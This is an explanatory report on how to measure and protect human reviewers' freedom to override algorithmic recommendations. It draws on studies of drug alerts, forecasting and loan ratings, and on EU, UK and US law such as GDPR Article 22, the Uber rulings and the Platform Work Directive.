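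The Seoul alerts appeared as text on the screen and required no response, so a doctor who ignored one counted as overriding it. In the Polish job centers, accepting the profile was the easiest course. Inattention therefore raises the override rate in Seoul and lowers it in Poland.

The rate also depends on what a hospital counts as an override. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. But the most common reasons they gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). If the doctors did what they wrote, about 60% of the overrides followed at least part of the advice. Not counting those as overrides would reduce the rate to about 37%.

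A hospital can lower its override rate by switching off the alerts that prescribers override most often. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, alerts stopped 96.9% of prescriptions at the "mandatory" level, 54.2% at the "warning" level and 1.0% at the "reminder" level. Some of this difference may be due to how serious the problems were rather than how forceful the alerts were. Overall, prescribers overrode 67% of alerts. Without the reminders, which stopped only 517 of 52,146 prescriptions, the rate would have been 44%.

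Employees may also make trivial edits to show that they are working. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies based in Britain, where staff adjusted an average of 75% of the software's forecasts. Many changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to leave a "calling card". Small adjustments did little to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Large ones tended to improve it, probably because forecasters wanted a good reason before risking a big change.

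One of the four companies, a retailer, adjusted only about 8% of its forecasts. But its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to review between them each week, or 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week. The low rate may therefore reflect a lack of time rather than confidence in the software. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, a later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

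Some people reject good advice because they want to look competent. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get a second, better-paid job. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

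The workers did this even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy. They feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. This fear was reasonable, because when Almog asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalized three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people relied less on AI when others could see it, even though the observers' opinions did not affect their pay and relying less on it lowered their chances of a performance bonus. In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-welfare staff worried about being accused of not using the tool. Monitoring can therefore raise or lower an override rate, depending on what staff think the observer wants.

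### Disagreements that leave no record

Staff can change the data behind a decision instead of overriding it, as Polish counselors could with the questionnaire. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. Software rated each applicant and automatically rejected anyone who missed a cutoff. Loan officers could not override a rejection, so the override rate was zero, but they could edit the application and request a new rating. They requested 442,255 ratings in total, and the bank's official records kept only the last one for each application.

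One application from May 2009 went like this:

1. The loan officer applied for a €4,000 loan on behalf of a customer with €23,000 in debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, and the bank required 11 or better, so the software rejected it.
2. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and reduced the debts to €10,000. The rating improved to 11.
3. The officer changed the debts to €19,000, and the rating missed the cutoff again.
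4. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

The official record showed an ordinary loan to a customer with an acceptable rating. The researchers found the earlier attempts only because a little-used risk-management system had stored them.

These officers earned a fee for each loan and lost nothing if the customer defaulted, so they were not necessarily defending customers against bad software. The default rate also rose with the number of attempts, by 10–15% for an increase of one standard deviation. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. However, an officer who sincerely thought a rating was unfair could have used the same method, and would also have left no override in the official records.

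The log of drug alerts in Seoul was misleading for a different reason. It listed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as heeded, an override rate of 52%. But in at least 155 of those 182 cases, a doctor re-entered the same prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these as overrides too, which brought the rate to 92.9%.

Other disagreements are never recorded, such as the extensions that naviHealth's coordinators wanted but didn't request, or the mistakes that junior employees decide not to raise with a supervisor. Appeals from the people affected could reveal some of these cases. But as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, a small number of appeals may mean only that people don't know the procedure or are afraid to use it.

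### When the rate becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An organization can lower its override rate by making overrides more burdensome, or raise it by demanding more overrides to show that its staff think for themselves. Either way, the rate becomes a less reliable measure of what staff believe.

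Suppose a regulator required an override rate of at least 5% as proof of human control. Staff in Office A disagree with only 20 of their 1,000 recommendations, so they would have to override 30 that they think are right, probably by making harmless changes such as moving an appointment by a day. Staff in Office B disagree with 200 of their 1,000 recommendations, so they could reach 5% by overriding 50 of those and still approve 150 that they believe are wrong.

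Some official guidance comes close to this. Green found documents warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was more careful. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it told organizations in 2019 to look for reviewers who both routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases. Staff in Office A could pass this test without inventing overrides.

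### Discretion as proof of human control

Green's survey of 41 policies includes ten documents about controversial risk-assessment tools in US courts and child protection. All ten emphasize that staff are free to disagree with the tools. For example, Allegheny County claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS tool for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, said agencies should encourage staff to override scores as appropriate. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

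Green argues that such assurances give a false sense of security. People usually call for overrides because an algorithm makes mistakes or leaves out something important. But most studies find that people are bad at recognizing an algorithm's mistakes, and that they give more weight to the factors it highlights. So overrides solve neither problem, and the freedom to override makes a flawed tool easier to defend. Green concludes that if an agency wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

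In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decisions, and that if it can change them, a judge may not notice its influence and so can't be relied on to correct for it.

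Green's argument is strongest when an agency already knows what is wrong with its algorithm. An agency can't fix a fault it hasn't discovered, and in Allegheny County staff resisted some wrong scores before anyone had found the glitch. Green mentions this case but sees it as an exception. He proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that their staff can oversee it effectively, and an override rate would not be enough to show this.

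Managers can reply that a low rate may reflect a good algorithm and more overrides could make decisions worse. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that predictions did not improve when US federal probation officers overrode risk scores. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

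A low override rate is not always a sign of pressure, since the algorithm may be good, but the manager needs independent evidence that it is. If an audit finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong and staff override only 2%, then at least 8% of all recommendations are wrong and take effect anyway. The audit would not show whether staff missed these errors or noticed them and kept quiet.

### Separating agreement, persuasion and pressure

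One way to tell Office A from Office B is to have staff in each office judge a random sample of 200 cases before they see the recommendations. If seeing a recommendation doesn't change their views, staff will disagree with about 4 recommendations in Office A and about 40 in Office B. The 95% confidence intervals for the disagreement rate would be roughly 0.5% to 5% for Office A and 15% to 26% for Office B, so 200 cases would be enough to tell them apart.

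However, this test also counts disagreements that would have disappeared once staff saw the recommendation. Suppose staff in an Office D initially disagree with 20% of recommendations, change their minds about nine-tenths of those, and override the rest, which make up 2% of all recommendations. The test would also count 40 disagreements in Office D, even though nobody there is suppressing an objection.

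To separate persuasion from pressure, the organization needs a second random sample, in which staff see the recommendation but can override it anonymously and at no personal cost. Overriding would take no more clicks than accepting, require no explanation and not count against anyone's quota. Only an outside researcher would know who had made each decision. In samples of 200 cases, the four offices would show:

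| | Disagreements before seeing the recommendation | Overrides when anonymous and free of cost | Overrides in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A (little disagreement) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Office B (pressure to accept) | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Office C (overrides for show) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Office D (persuasion) | 40 | 4 | 4 |

A fall between the first two columns indicates persuasion. A fall between the last two indicates pressure to accept, and a rise there, as in Office C, indicates pressure to override.

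Almog's experiment used part of this design. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and only some had to reveal how often they switched, so the 4.3-point difference in switching between the two groups measures the effect of being watched. But the job was a 30-minute image task for an employer who wanted accurate answers, so the result doesn't show how much people would hold back if overriding could get them fired.

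The two samples should use different cases, because committing to an answer can make people reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), eight veterinary radiologists recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's findings, and they revised only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's. Another 11 saw the AI's findings from the start and reported 71% of the problems it had flagged, compared with 65% in the first group. An organization that counted only revisions would therefore underestimate how much the AI normally influences its staff.

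These samples also don't show whether persuasion led to better decisions. On the findings where the correct answer was most reliable, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start did slightly better when the AI was right (96% accuracy against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With only 19 participants, these small differences could be due to chance. To judge whether persuasion helps, an organization needs cases where it can establish the right answer.

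Making overrides anonymous could also make reviewers careless. In the earlier trial on antibiotics, having to explain prescriptions stopped many bad ones. If staff override more when nobody is checking, some of the extra overrides may be mistakes. The organization could have a second person check these decisions before they take effect, or it could make the exercise hypothetical, though staff might then take it less seriously. Staff in a small office may not believe that the test is anonymous, and they would then continue to hold back.

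### Planted errors

An organization can also plant errors, as Anthropic did in its coding study, and count how many its staff reject. The ICO's audit guide *Human review* suggests a form of "mystery shopping" in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in reviewers' training.

The test should also include correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The doctors in Seoul, for example, overrode 96% of irrelevant alerts but also 54% of relevant ones. Comparing the two rates reveals more about their judgment than either rate alone.

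Planted errors can also help distinguish inattention from pressure. Suppose staff reject 10 of 50 planted errors in ordinary work but 40 of 50 when they can override anonymously, without penalty or extra work. They notice most errors but usually accept them in ordinary work, so the organization should make overriding easier. If they reject only 10 in both conditions, they probably don't notice the other 40, and more time or better training may help more.

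Researchers can't always run such a test safely. A false risk score could leave a child in danger or send investigators to a family for no reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that a randomized trial would be unethical, but the glitch in Allegheny County created similar conditions by accident. Staff investigated 66% of all families the software flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore recognized the false flags somewhat better than chance, but still investigated most of those families.

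Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a false flag meant only that the correct score was below the cutoff, and the child could still have been unsafe. Staff did better with scores that were too low. When the software showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

The glitch was not a randomized experiment, and the staff had advantages other reviewers may lack. They could look up the records the software had misread, and they had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. Staff who have always worked with a score might be worse at noticing a false one.

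Planted errors can be unrepresentative in other ways. Obvious ones make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Reviewers who expect a test may also pay unusually close attention. Regular testing might therefore improve their work, but the results would then overstate how well they perform without it.

### Checking accepted cases and splitting the rate

An audit of accepted cases can find errors that a count of overrides leaves out. In Office B, staff accept 980 recommendations a month but disagree with 180 of them, or 18%. An auditor who shared their views would dispute about 37 decisions in a sample of 200 accepted cases, and none in a similar sample from Office A. *READY or Not* likewise recommends measuring how often human review succeeds, or at least stating the assumed success rate.

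Auditors don't always agree, though. In Park and colleagues' study, three clinicians judged whether each doctor had responded appropriately. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If an organization relies on a single auditor for such difficult judgments, the results may depend as much on the auditor as on the staff. An auditor's verdict also doesn't show whether the original reviewer had doubts.

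Splitting the override rate by type of case can reveal where review is missing. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring software that labels candidates by color. Managers might review some of the "amber" candidates but approve the rejection of the "red" ones without reviewing them. If the software labels 20 candidates amber and 80 red, and a manager overrides 8 of the amber recommendations, the overall rate is 8%, which looks like active oversight even though 80 candidates have had no real review.

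Comparing employees can also help. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examines alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with kidney problems. Prescribers who received 20 alerts or fewer overrode an average of 70% of them, while the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. The second group may have had alert fatigue, or more patients for whom the alerts were irrelevant. The researchers checked 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate, so many of the dismissed alerts deserved attention.

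Differences between individuals may also be due to chance, especially if overrides are rare. If reviewers override 2% of cases on average, about 13% of those who handle 100 cases each will have no overrides, even if all reviewers are equally careful and get the same mix of cases. With 500 cases each, almost every reviewer should have at least one, so a manager would have good reason to examine the work of someone who had none.

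## Laws that protect the freedom to override

Laws on automated decisions differ in how much they help a reviewer who disagrees with a recommendation. Some only require a person to take part in the decision, while others require that person to have the authority and competence to change it. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further and prohibits companies from punishing people for overseeing their software. These requirements catch different pressures:

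| What the law requires | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part | Decisions that software makes alone | Approval without real review, whatever the cause |
| The person has authority and competence | Bans on overriding, secret scoring rules, perhaps impossible caseloads | Deviation targets, one-sided justification, fear of blame |
| The person is protected from punishment | Dismissal, discipline or a bad appraisal for overriding | Extra clicks and typing, blame from the public |

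### Decisions without a person

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific national laws, but organizations that rely on these exceptions must provide safeguards.

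A company cannot escape the word "solely" in the rule just by having an employee click a button, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The guidelines call for a reviewer with the "authority and competence to change the decision". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court may therefore treat the score as the decision if an organization pressures its staff into following nearly every score. However, one company had supplied the score to another in that case, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to software that an organization runs itself.

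In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest penalty under Article 22, over events between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

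Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. A final ruling could take years. Three earlier Dutch fines against the company are still unresolved, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

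### Uber's review team in Kraków

An earlier Dutch case involved a company that did have reviewers. Uber had dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialized team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before it closed a driver's account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

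On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's dismissals of drivers as solely automated because Uber had not shown that the work of its review team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, explains. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before deactivating them. The judges also had no example of the team basing a decision on a conversation with a blocked driver. Uber had not made clear how qualified the reviewers were, according to the AI Incident Database.

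The ruling requires the company to prove that its reviewers do real work, and two signatures are not enough. The court reached this conclusion without an override rate, by looking at whether the reviewers had gathered any information that the software lacked. This is a better test than an override rate, because a reviewer who never hears the driver's side has little basis for disagreeing with the software. But a company could pass it and still discourage overrides. If Uber's reviewers had phoned every driver, the calls would have counted in Uber's favor even if the reviewers had a target for how many accounts to close.

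The drivers also won less than the ruling's reputation suggests. They had asked for information about how Uber reached its decisions, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had breached the right to this information for three of the four. The court did not order Uber to take the drivers back. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

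### Authority, competence and time

The Dutch regulator has since tried to define real review more precisely. Its March 2025 draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on court decisions, research and the experience of the regulator's own staff. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance, published on July 23, applies to every sector and requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out.

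If ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, Cigna's doctors could not have met that standard, and Polish job-center counselors would have struggled to meet it too. The standard gives less protection to a reviewer who examines a case properly, concludes that the software is wrong, and accepts its recommendation anyway to avoid trouble. The guidance is only the regulator's interpretation of Article 22, so a reviewer can't sue an employer for ignoring it.

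In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into statute. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The same Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. Organizations could previously make a significant decision by software alone only under a few exceptions. They can now do so on most legal grounds, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Suppose a lender's staff approve every rejection the software recommends because they are afraid of missing a quota. If a regulator finds their review meaningless,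 the lender may be able to keep the system and add a complaints procedure. The pressure not to override the software would then fall on whoever handles the complaints.

The UK's regulator, the ICO, addresses the pressures on staff more directly. Its AI guidance, which predates the Act, tells organizations to give staff "appropriate authority, incentives and support" to override a system where necessary. A deviation target is hard to reconcile with giving staff incentives to override. The ICO's hiring example, in which managers review amber candidates but not red ones, also suggests that, under the new test, a company can't use its careful reviews of some people to show that it reviewed the others. It is not yet clear how strictly the ICO will enforce any of this. Privacy International has reported no decision on its complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool.

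Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". High-risk uses include hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits.

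Article 14 of the EU AI Act would prohibit a screen with no way to reject a recommendation. It is less clear whether it would prohibit a screen where rejecting takes six clicks and accepting takes one, because the reviewer can still override. A regulator could interpret the "necessary support" in Article 26 to include enough time for review. Neither article prohibits an employer from disciplining someone who overrides too often.

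These two articles do not apply yet, so nobody has enforced them. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once they apply, an organization that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

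### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organize work people do for customers, such as driving and delivery. Article 10 sets out the duties that matter most for overrides:

- The platform must have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual automated decisions.
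- Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, "including for overriding automated decisions".
- They "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing it.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how such decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives.
- If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the software or switching it off.
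- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

The staffing duty could apply to quotas that don't mention overrides. The reviewers in the earlier example need 2 minutes to accept a recommendation and 20 to override it. A platform with 1,000 decisions a day needs only five reviewers if each handles 200. If the reviewers disagree with 10% of the recommendations and override all of those, the work takes 3,800 minutes, which is a full day's work for about eight people. A regulator could ask for these figures and conclude that five reviewers are not enough.

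"Other adverse treatment" is broad enough that it probably covers a lost bonus or a poor appraisal as well as a formal warning. It would be harder to apply the phrase to a target that is the same for everyone. If overriding decisions slowed a reviewer down, the platform could say that it disciplined the reviewer for handling too few cases, not for overriding.

The directive gives these reviewers little help in proving the real reason for a dismissal. For example, a platform might dismiss a reviewer for low productivity after that reviewer cancels 12% of recommended suspensions while colleagues cancel 4%. If a driver shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. But Article 23 refers to "persons performing platform work", meaning the drivers and couriers, and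 so does Article 22, which protects people who complain. The reviewer would have to rely on Article 10 and national rules on proof.

The text also leaves unclear who counts as a protected reviewer. Article 10 protects the people a platform puts in charge of "oversight and evaluation". The provision on closing accounts requires only "a human being" and does not repeat the requirements for authority or protection. A platform might therefore appoint a small oversight team with full protection and leave the suspensions to hundreds of support agents on strict quotas. A court could reject this arrangement by holding that anyone who decides whether to follow a recommended suspension is overseeing the software.

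Couriers who refuse assignments get different protections. Platforms must tell them how their behavior affects automated decisions, which should include the effect of a low acceptance rate. The directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Read broadly, this definition would cover a low place in a ranking like Deliveroo's, so a human would have to make that decision, but it probably wouldn't cover the loss of a 5% bonus.

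Article 12 also bans platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. In research for Human Rights Watch across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A genuinely self-employed driver in that position could not rely on Article 12, because this ban covers only people with an employment relationship.

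The directive covers only platform companies, so it does not protect job-center counselors, immigration officials or nurses at insurers, who can face the same pressure to accept algorithmic recommendations.

### Who met the deadline

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, who cites a survey by the news site EUobserver. Together with Simet and Bacciarelli's account from the day before the deadline, it gives this picture:

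| Position at the deadline | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted the required laws | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Met some of the requirements | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Already had laws on platform workers' employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| Still drafting, with the labor minister expecting to miss the deadline | France |
| Had not published a draft | Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark |

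Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three adopters, leaving out Lithuania. A country can also pass a law that doesn't accurately copy every part of the directive, so the countries in the first row may not give reviewers the full protection of Article 10. Unions warn that some of the other countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

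The delay matters because a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company. A reviewer fired by a German platform for overriding suspensions can ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive, but can't sue the platform under Article 10 itself. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting whistleblower protections late.

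Once national laws are in place, data protection authorities will enforce the rules on automated management "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". They will be able to impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A dismissed reviewer's case looks more like an employment dispute, so it may go to a labor court instead.

### Health insurance in the United States

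US rules for health insurers focus on who makes a denial and on what basis. Since January 2024, a CMS rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history and their doctor's recommendations. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial made on medical grounds.

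In February 2024, CMS explained how this rule applies to software such as nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. An insurer that stopped paying for a patient like Frances Walter only because the predicted stay was over would now be breaking the rule.

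The rule and guidance don't mention employees' performance targets. An insurer could reassess every patient, send every proposed denial to a physician and still require its coordinators to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. CMS could act if the resulting denials broke Medicare's coverage criteria, but it would have to find them case by case, and the target would remain lawful under the rule.

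California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets stricter limits on the software. An algorithm may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the files would not meet this requirement. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review the software's performance and let regulators inspect it.

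However, a doctor who opens the files may still have a quota like Debby Day's, because SB 1120 does not regulate productivity scores either. The law also does not protect most staff at companies like NaviHealth, or their patients, because federal law overrides state rules of this kind for Medicare Advantage plans.

A federal rule restricts how private plans in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, pay the people who review care. The plans may not pay reviewers in a way that gives them an incentive to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services. This could prohibit a bonus for meeting a target on how far decisions may deviate from an algorithm's. Because the rule concerns pay, it may not prohibit plans from warning or dismissing reviewers who miss the target.

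The best-known challenges to insurers' algorithms have come from private lawsuits, such as the one by Gene Lokken's estate, rather than from regulators enforcing the Medicare rule or SB 1120. Lawsuits can also uncover performance targets, as the March 2026 order to produce coordinators' records did, but patients have to sue first and may wait years for an answer.

### Does requiring a human make weak systems look safe?

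If the law requires only that a person take part in a decision, an organization can comply by adding a reviewer and leaving a faulty algorithm in place. Green's main criticism of such policies is that the reviewer's signature then makes the decision easier to defend.

In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and decide who is offered each ride. If the claim succeeds and Uber hires people to approve each offer, those reviewers would have a few seconds per ride and no reason to disagree with the software. Drivers would gain more from a right to see and challenge the pay formula.

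The criticism applies less to a duty to protect reviewers or to evaluate the system. Staff in the hypothetical Office B kept quiet about 180 disagreements a month. If they did so because they feared discipline, protecting them could lead them to voice many of these objections, which would provide evidence of the software's faults. Protection wouldn't reveal errors the staff hadn't noticed, but an evaluation of the decisions' effects could still find them. The Platform Work Directive requires both protection and evaluation, along with steps to prevent the same violations from recurring.

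Even so, platforms carry out these evaluations themselves, and the directive does not require an independent auditor. Workers' representatives take part, and a larger platform may have to pay for an expert to advise them when it introduces or substantially changes an automated system. A platform that wanted a favorable result could still choose which effects to measure. Regulators can request the findings. In the four countries that met the deadline, platforms should have to complete their first evaluations by about the end of 2028.
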